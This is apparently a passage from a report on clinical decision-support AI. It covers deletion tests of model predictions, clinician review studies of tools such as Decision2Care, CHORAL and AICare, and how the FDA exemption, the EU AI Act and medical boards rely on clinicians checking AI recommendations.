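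Suppose 20% of the recommendations were wrong and the two percentages are the shares of recommendations that clinicians trusted. If trust had nothing to do with correctness, clinicians would trust 54 wrong recommendations in every thousand without fact-checking and 133 with it. If the links exposed every error, all 665 recommendations per thousand that clinicians trusted with fact-checking could be right. The reported rise in trust is compatible with both possibilities. Clinicians may also have trusted the recommendations too little at first, in which case some of the increase would be an improvement even if they checked nothing.

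*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) applies a similar standard to the patient's own chart in VERDICT, a system that matches patients to clinical trials. Each claim in VERDICT's reasons should trace either to evidence about the patient or to an assumption from an explicit policy. Labelling the assumptions would help with the problem Kamalov found, where explanations gave weight to scans that patients had never had. In blinded comparisons, one clinician preferred VERDICT's reasons to those of two other systems, but each comparison covered only 16 patient-trial pairs.

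### Running the prediction again without a finding

A deletion test can show whether a finding changed the prediction, which neither kind of link can do. The test is practical in a clinic only if the tool is fast. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast tool, Decision2Care, which diagnoses emergency patients, selects treatments and estimates the risk of death.

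Decision2Care asks a model a series of questions with fixed answers, such as which of several diseases the patient has or whether to order a particular test now, and gets a probability for each answer instead of generating text. A separate program then applies fixed rules, choosing the most probable action and ordering a test if its probability is at least 0.5. Decision2Care saves every question, the information available at the time and the probabilities, so a reviewer can later repeat a question with one result removed.

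The researchers tested it on the records of 546 emergency admissions for 12 diseases. It diagnosed 86.5% correctly, in a median of 2.2 seconds. Agents that reason in text, built on three large language models, diagnosed 86.1% to 91.7% correctly but took more than 90 seconds.

Bao and colleagues then removed one source of information at a time from each patient's final chart and repeated the diagnosis. Among the patients with pancreatitis, 37 had results for lipase or amylase, the enzymes doctors use to diagnose it. Without those results, accuracy in this group fell by 54.1 percentage points, a net loss of 20 correct diagnoses. Removing any other source left accuracy unchanged.

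Removing the enzyme results lowered accuracy by only 9.9 points, or 15 diagnoses, across all 152 patients who had them. There must therefore have been a net gain of about five correct diagnoses among patients with other diseases. With so few cases, this could be chance, but a test result can help diagnose some patients and mislead with others.

Among patients who had these reports, accuracy across all diseases fell by 24.4 points without CT reports and 16.4 points without ultrasound reports. Removing routine blood tests, the physical examination or vital signs changed accuracy by 1.3 points or less. These sources may matter more than that suggests if they contained the same information, as the woman's diabetes code and prescription do.

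The same method can help explain individual errors. After each diagnosis, the model gave a probability that the diagnosis was correct, and the researchers simulated sending every case below 0.70 to a clinician. That left 269 diagnoses, of which four were wrong. In all four, the model's probability rose from between 0.23 and 0.47 to between 0.72 and 0.85 when it read an imaging report. Each report was for a different patient, so the errors had no common source. Removing the reports from that type of scan corrected three of the four diagnoses.

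The fourth patient had pancreatitis caused by gallstones. But the ultrasound report described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis" (inflammation of the gallbladder), and Decision2Care adopted that diagnosis without ordering a lipase test. When the researchers added the lipase result from the patient's record, Decision2Care's diagnosis stayed the same, but its confidence fell to 0.62, low enough to send the case to a clinician.

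A provenance link to that ultrasound report would have reassured a doctor, since the quotation was accurate, clearly relevant and about the right patient. The saved probabilities showed how much one phrase had raised the model's confidence, which the link could not show.

Clinicians who rerun a tool have to allow for random variation in its output. When Bao and colleagues repeated the treatment questions unchanged, the probabilities for treatments the model had selected changed by an average of 0.012, and 73 of 3,875 decisions changed. If the woman's dementia tool varied by a similar amount, a fall from 62% to 61% after deleting the sentence about her husband could be random variation, but a fall to 35% would be far too large to explain that way.

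What replaces the finding also matters. In another test, the researchers changed the results that would confirm each disease to normal ones and repeated the whole work-up. Accuracy fell to 22.2%, because a normal result, unlike a missing one, is evidence against the disease. A doctor correcting the woman's prediction should therefore delete the misread sentence rather than replace it with "no memory complaint", which would add a finding that nobody had made.

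Removing each of eight cited factors in turn would take about 18 seconds at 2.2 seconds per run. Exact Shapley values for eight factors require running all 256 combinations, which would take about nine minutes. A dashboard could easily offer the 18-second test as a button. The test would probably be slower in Cerebra, which would have to repeat its debate for each run. Bao and colleagues ran these tests themselves, so we don't yet know whether doctors would use such a button and interpret the answer correctly.

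### Three clinicians review the tool's work

Bao and colleagues asked three intensive-care clinicians, who all co-wrote the paper, to review Decision2Care's predictions of death. Each clinician independently assessed the same 72 cases, giving 216 assessments in total. The researchers deliberately included many wrong predictions. Decision2Care had been wrong about survival to 90 days in 33 of the 72 cases (46%), compared with 26% of all the cases from which the sample was drawn.

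In the first stage, the clinicians saw every record available eight hours after the patient's arrival, a median of 124 per case, but not the tool's output. They estimated the patient's chance of dying and marked the records they considered essential. In the second stage, they saw which records Decision2Care had read, in what order, and what it had predicted, so they could compare these with judgements the tool had not influenced. They did not know the patient's outcome in either stage.

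| What the review measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of available records that Decision2Care had read (median) | 54% |
| Records marked essential by clinicians that it had read | 1,297 of 1,397 (93%) |
| Assessments that found no essential record unread | 196 of 216 (91%) |
| Assessments that rated the prediction as at least defensible | 182 of 216 (84%) |
| Clinician's own prediction (median) | 3.4 minutes |
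| Review of the tool's work (median) | 1.2 minutes |

The first three results concern omissions, which a list of cited factors can't reveal. The clinicians could notice omissions here because they had decided what was essential before they saw what the tool had read. But a record the tool read may still have had no effect on its prediction.

The 84% is less reassuring than it looks because clinicians who reviewed the evidence still accepted most of the wrong predictions as defensible. The 33 wrong predictions account for 99 of the 216 assessments, and only 34 assessments rated a prediction as less than defensible. Even if all 34 concerned wrong predictions, the clinicians must have accepted at least 65 of those 99 as defensible. This doesn't show that they reviewed carelessly, since a sensible estimate can turn out wrong, and in 20 of the 33 cases at least two of the three clinicians had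 also predicted the outcome incorrectly.

The clinicians did not revise their own estimates after seeing the tool's, so the study can't show how far they would have relied on it. They had also spent 3.4 minutes with the patient's records before the 1.2-minute review. A doctor who went straight to the review would save those 3.4 minutes but would not have the independent list of essential records that revealed the omissions.

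### Showing clinicians what they could dispute

Clinicians may find it easier to question a prediction if they can see the arguments against it. Koh, Kang and colleagues (2026) built *CHORAL*, a system that uses phone and sensor data to estimate how a person's mental health will develop over the next two weeks. Four agents assess the same data, one each for depression, anxiety, stress and sleep, before seeing one another's conclusions. Another agent combines their assessments, and the first four review the result. The system keeps their objections visible, along with the evidence for them.

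Twenty-two psychiatry clinicians each reviewed two cases with CHORAL and two with a simpler version, in which one agent did all the work in a single step. They rated both versions on seven-point scales.

| What clinicians rated | Simpler version | CHORAL | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing the supporting evidence | 5.20 | 5.55 | No |
| Identifying alternative interpretations | 4.25 | 5.41 | Yes |
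| Finding grounds to challenge the judgement | 4.45 | 5.07 | Yes |
| Telling what to rely on from what to verify | 4.61 | 5.11 | Yes |
| Low risk of an inappropriate judgement | 5.32 | 5.43 | No |

CHORAL's advantage was more in helping clinicians dispute how the evidence was interpreted than in helping them find it. This matters mainly for relevance and alignment, because it gives clinicians a reason to doubt an interpretation they might otherwise have shared. One clinician described noticing that two agents disagreed and going back to the patient's data to see which agent it better supported.

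These ratings measure perceived support, and Koh and colleagues say they don't show whether clinicians relied on the right parts of the output. The clinicians never learned the outcomes, and CHORAL made many errors they could have disputed. Its balanced accuracy was 0.673, almost the same as the 0.672 from assuming that nothing would change. It caught 40% of deteriorations, whereas assuming no change catches none, but only 29% of its warnings were correct. A better test would check whether clinicians mostly challenged the judgements that were wrong.

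In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) measured clinicians' decisions with and without AICare, a tool that plots a patient's predicted risk over successive visits and lists the factors with the most weight. Clicking on a factor adds its past values to the plot, so a clinician can check a cited laboratory result and its trend in one step. Sixteen clinicians in nephrology (kidney medicine) and obstetrics each assessed ten real cases, five with AICare and five with an ordinary display of the same data. Nephrology participants predicted death within a year, and obstetricians predicted preterm birth.

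Participants reported a significantly lower mental workload with AICare. The researchers analysed accuracy only for eight nephrology participants at one hospital, who scored 72.5% with the tool and 62.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the tool, accuracy rose from 56% to 80% for the five senior participants and fell from 73% to 60% for the three juniors. Each participant had five cases in each condition, so the juniors' decline amounts to two answers out of 15.

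Screen recordings of 12 participants suggest a possible reason for any difference. The nine seniors hovered over points on the risk curve, paged through the list of factors and compared the two views significantly more often than the three juniors did. Zhu and colleagues describe the seniors as testing the tool's logic and the juniors as using it to structure their own analysis. Three people are too few to support a general claim about junior clinicians, and hovering over a point doesn't prove that someone has checked it. Unlike questionnaires, though, the recordings show whether people used the features that let them inspect the evidence.

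AICare's usability score was only 63.91, and several participants found the risk plot cluttered when it showed many factors at once. Some of CHORAL's users also said they wouldn't read all of its reasoning during an appointment. They wanted to see only the disagreements, changes and open questions.

### The time it takes, and links that nobody opens

AICare added little time overall. In the recorded sessions, cases took an average of 118 seconds with the tool and 113 without it. Seniors took longer with it (132 seconds against 114) and juniors were faster (75 against 111), although neither difference was statistically significant. The juniors also inspected less, so they may have saved time partly by skipping checks.

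None of these studies timed the use of provenance links. Without a link, checking a factor might take about 2.4 minutes, the estimate based on Chung and colleagues' work. Suppose a link reduces this to 20 seconds, one factor in a list of eight is false, and the doctor recognises 80% of the false factors they check. Suppose also, as in the earlier example about unfamiliar factors, that 60% of false factors and 10% of true ones surprise the doctor.

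| What the doctor does | Factors opened | Chance of catching the error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks three at random, without links | 3 | 30% | 7 minutes |
| Opens every link | 8 | 80% | Under 3 minutes |
| Opens links only for surprising factors | 1.3 on average | 48% | About 26 seconds |
| Opens one link at random | 1 | 10% | 20 seconds |
| Opens none | 0 | 0% | None |

Linking each factor to its source could make a thorough check short enough for an ordinary appointment. But links may also discourage checking, because a list with a source behind every item looks as if someone has already checked it. A doctor who used to look up three factors might then open no links, catch fewer errors and trust the list more.

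Some indirect evidence suggests that supporting information can reassure people even when they don't read all of it or can't describe it afterwards. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, 2024), physicians saw predictions for 12 invented patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, along with information about how the model had been validated. They rated the predictions as more reliable after viewing this information, but most could not describe the validation procedures. One user of CHORAL, a multi-agent system, said they probably wouldn't read every exchange between the agents, but felt more comfortable "just knowing that the final answer was checked from several angles". All of CHORAL's agents run on the same underlying model, so their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right.

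But links are useful even if doctors don't open all of them. In the table, opening only the surprising ones catches more errors than checking three factors at random, and takes a fraction of the time. Participants in the study by Parambath and colleagues also said they wanted to check selectively. This habit, however, misses false factors the doctor expects to be true, such as the woman's "memory complaint".

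For that kind of error, the dashboard could show the full sentence without a click, at least for the factor whose removal changes the prediction most. One sentence takes a few seconds to read, and the doctor could notice the word "husband" without looking for it. Showing every source in full would bring back the clutter that AICare's users complained about.

Developers could test the objection by planting false factors in realistic patient records, then comparing lists with and without links. They would need to count the links clinicians opened, the errors they caught and the decisions they changed, and ask them how much they trusted the tool.

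## What regulators and medical boards assume about clinicians' ability to check

In the United States, a developer can keep some medical software out of device regulation by giving clinicians enough information to review its recommendations themselves. European law and American medical boards also rely on professionals to catch a tool's mistakes, but neither exempts the tool on that basis.

### The American exemption

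Congress created the exemption in 2016. Under the U.S. Code's *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use*, a software function is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
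3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional "to independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on them.

The fourth condition concerns the developer's intent, so a developer can meet it without showing that anyone reviews the basis or finds errors in it.

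The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it interprets these conditions in its non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026 without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size.

The FDA is strict about software that analyzes medical images. It treats software that measures a structure on a scan as a medical device, but it may not treat software that analyzes the radiologist's written report as one.

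The FDA has become more lenient about risk scores. According to Gonzalez and Newberger, its 2022 guidance stated that software giving a risk score for a specific disease failed the third condition. The FDA dropped that statement from the new version but didn't state that risk scores pass. Instead, it lists several for which it intends to use enforcement discretion, meaning it does not plan to enforce the device rules. One example predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood marker. If the same software predicted an event within 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it.

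That difference comes from the FDA's treatment of urgent decisions. Software for a time-critical task fails the fourth condition because the professional probably won't have time to review the basis. The FDA adds that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion, and cites one 2004 conference paper for this. Urgency may matter less than the FDA suggests. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, a ten-second timer made pathologists follow the AI's estimates only slightly more.

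The FDA also judges urgency by the clinical task rather than the clinician's schedule. A three-year dementia prediction is not urgent, so by this standard the doctor has time to review it. In its examples of software that passes, the FDA writes that the professional is "expected to have sufficient time and training". But the woman's doctor has a ten-minute appointment, which is too short to check eight cited factors without links.

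### How a tool like Cerebra would fare

Cerebra would almost certainly be a device if a company sold it in the United States with its image agent. The agent measures the volumes of brain regions on MRI, which is the kind of analysis the first condition excludes. In a similar example, the FDA says it would use enforcement discretion for software that drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment from the patient's diagnosis, age, other illnesses and preferences, but not if the software also analysed PET scans.

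A version that read only coded records and notes would have a better chance of escaping regulation.

| Condition | Cerebra with scans | Codes and notes only |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis of images or signals | Fails | Probably passes |
| Uses medical information | Fails for the scans | Passes for most inputs, but some may lack accepted relevance |
| Supports a professional's decision | Unclear for a risk score | Unclear, but the FDA may not enforce the rules |
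| Professional can review the basis | Unclear | Unclear |

For the second condition, the FDA expects "well-understood and accepted sources" to support an input's relevance to patient care. Diabetes would easily meet this standard, but Cerebra's records model uses thousands of features, and some, like the ingrown toenail, may predict dementia without mattering to the patient's care. The FDA would no longer be lenient with the software in the cardiovascular example if it added genetic data without established relevance.

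On the third, Cerebra's estimate of three-year dementia risk resembles another example the FDA treats leniently, a tool that estimates a patient's risk of dying within a year of a lung transplant. Cerebra's suggested actions would be acceptable as a list of options, but a single recommendation would be acceptable only if no other option were "clinically appropriate", a phrase the FDA illustrates but doesn't define.

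The fourth condition is the hardest to judge. The FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs, describe the method and its validation in plain language, and point out missing or unexpected data. Pointing out missing data would help doctors spot reasons based on tests that a patient never had. The FDA describes a mammography tool that fails, partly because the doctor cannot understand "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

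That phrase comes close to requiring faithfulness. Cerebra lists factors, but a doctor can't tell whether those factors raised the score or a debate rule or a lesson from the notebook did. The FDA doesn't say how a developer should show that the variables on the screen are the influential ones, so a reviewer with no deletion test to compare against might accept a plausible list.

A company could also sell the codes-and-notes version separately. When a product combines device and non-device functions, the U.S. Code bars the FDA from regulating the non-device part as a device, although the FDA may assess how that part affects the rest. The notes agent, whose evidence takes the most reading to check, could then reach doctors without FDA review. Without the image agent, the error about the woman's husband would remain, and the final risk in the worked example would still be 62%.

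The FDA can bring exempt software back under regulation if it finds that using the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. It must first publish a proposed order and allow at least 30 days for comment. When deciding whether such consequences are likely, it must consider whether professionals have a "reasonable opportunity" to review the basis for the software's recommendations. This is a better test than the developer's intent, but the FDA would apply it to a particular product only after suspecting harm.

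The FDA issued a discussion paper in August 2026 on generative AI in software that is a medical device. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes a scheme that would assess how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. A tool that only advises a doctor would presumably count as less independent, so its rating would also depend on how well the doctor can check it.

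### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has no equivalent exemption. It requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if device law requires an outside body to assess it. Cerebra would probably count as high-risk, because European device law generally requires such an assessment for software that informs diagnosis.

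Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or disregard it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Under Article 13, the instructions must cover, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

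The Act doesn't specify how much over-reliance is too much, or whether an explanation has to show what moved the prediction. It also doesn't guarantee the overseer a set amount of time, though a hospital could reasonably count time as "support". Knowing about automation bias may not protect clinicians from it. The physicians in the trial with planted errors had 20 hours of training in using AI, and those exposed to the errors still did worse.

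Article 86 gives patients a separate right to an explanation, but it covers a different list of high-risk uses, in the Act's Annex III. A patient whose doctor used a dementia tool that was high-risk only because it was a medical device would not have this right. Where the right applies, the explanation has to cover the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, but not how the model weighed each finding.

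Most of these duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July, partly because technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, which include medical devices. Standards could clarify some of the undefined terms, and a developer who follows an official standard is presumed to comply. By October 2026, the EU had published only one for high-risk systems, on quality management.

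The 2026 amendment also weakened a duty relevant to clinicians' ability to recognise errors. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge. A European Commission proposal (2025) to simplify medical device law would move these devices to a part of the Act's product list where the high-risk duties apply to developers mostly through device law rather than directly.

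### The physician remains responsible

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license and discipline American doctors, holds in its 2024 policy on AI in clinical practice that physicians are ultimately responsible for using AI and accountable for any harm that results. Under the policy, a physician who follows an AI recommendation should be ready to explain why, and one who departs from it should document the reason.

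Requiring a rationale discourages doctors from simply copying the tool's answer. But the 76-year-old woman's doctor could sincerely give "memory complaint" as the rationale, because it was on the screen, came with an accurate quotation and matched what the doctor already thought. The policy may also make agreeing slightly easier than disagreeing, since a doctor who departs from the advice has more to write down.

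Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Their argument is clearly right for faithfulness, because only someone who can rerun or inspect the model can test it. It is less convincing for record match, because a doctor can open the progress note and see whose memory it describes. The FDA regulates products and the boards discipline doctors, so a new duty for developers wouldn't by itself change what the boards expect.

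### Five premises behind professional review

Professional review protects patients from a tool's errors only if the tool shows the real basis for its prediction and the clinician can reach the record, has time to read it, can recognise an error, and will act on it.

| Premise | FDA exemption | EU AI Act | Medical boards' policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The basis is real | Asks for the key variables but sets no test | Asks for information relevant to explaining the output, where applicable | Assumed |
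| The record is within reach | Asks for the inputs but not for links to them | Not specified | Assumed |
| There is time | Excludes urgent tasks and otherwise assumes it | Left to the hospital's "support" | Assumed |
| The clinician can recognise an error | Asks for understandable information | Requires competence and training | Expected of the physician |
| The clinician will act on it | Assumed | Requires the ability to override the system | Encouraged by accountability |

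The EU addresses more of these assumptions than the others do, and the medical boards do the most to motivate clinicians to check. None of them does much to give clinicians time to check during an ordinary appointment.

That gap could matter more than it seems. Suppose a cited factor is false, and the doctor can reach the source note 95% of the time, has time to read it 50% of the time, recognises the error in 80% of the notes they read, and acts on 90% of the errors they recognise. The chance that review corrects the error is

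$$0.95\times 0.50\times 0.80\times 0.90\approx 0.34$$

Training that raised recognition to 90% would increase this only to 38%, while giving the doctor time to read the note in 90% of cases would increase it to 62%. These figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies whenever time is the scarcest of the four.

The calculation leaves out the first premise because the other four can't make up for it if it is false. If the factor did not drive the prediction, a doctor who catches the error has corrected the list but still doesn't know whether the prediction is sound.

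### The case for relying on professional review

Regulators can reply that review doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. If it corrects a third of false factors, patients are better off than with no review, provided doctors don't also discard too many good predictions. Clinicians also know things the tool doesn't. The woman's doctor has heard her repeat a question and can test her memory directly. In the pneumonia project, doctors' knowledge exposed the danger in the asthma rule.

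The American exemption also makes good sense for simpler software. One of the FDA's examples is a program that lists treatments for kidney failure by comparing a patient's diagnosis and test results with a published guideline. It shows the doctor how the patient meets the guideline's criteria and whether any expected data were missing. The basis shown is the real one, and the doctor can confirm it by reading the guideline, checking the results and arriving at the same list. Requiring FDA review of every such program would delay useful tools and probably prevent few errors. The FDA commissioner gave a similar reason for the 2026 revisions, which he said would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", according to Gonzalez and Newberger.

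This argument is much weaker for a model trained on thousands of features, because the doctor cannot work through the calculation. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, heatmaps did not significantly protect clinicians from biased models. For tools like these, regulators can reasonably require clinician review in addition to outside testing, as the EU plans to, but accepting it as a substitute for that testing is risky.

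The FDA could narrow the gap without a new law. Its guidance already notes that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether they meet the fourth condition. For tools that cite patient-specific factors, the agency could recommend that these tests include false factors and use appointments of realistic length.
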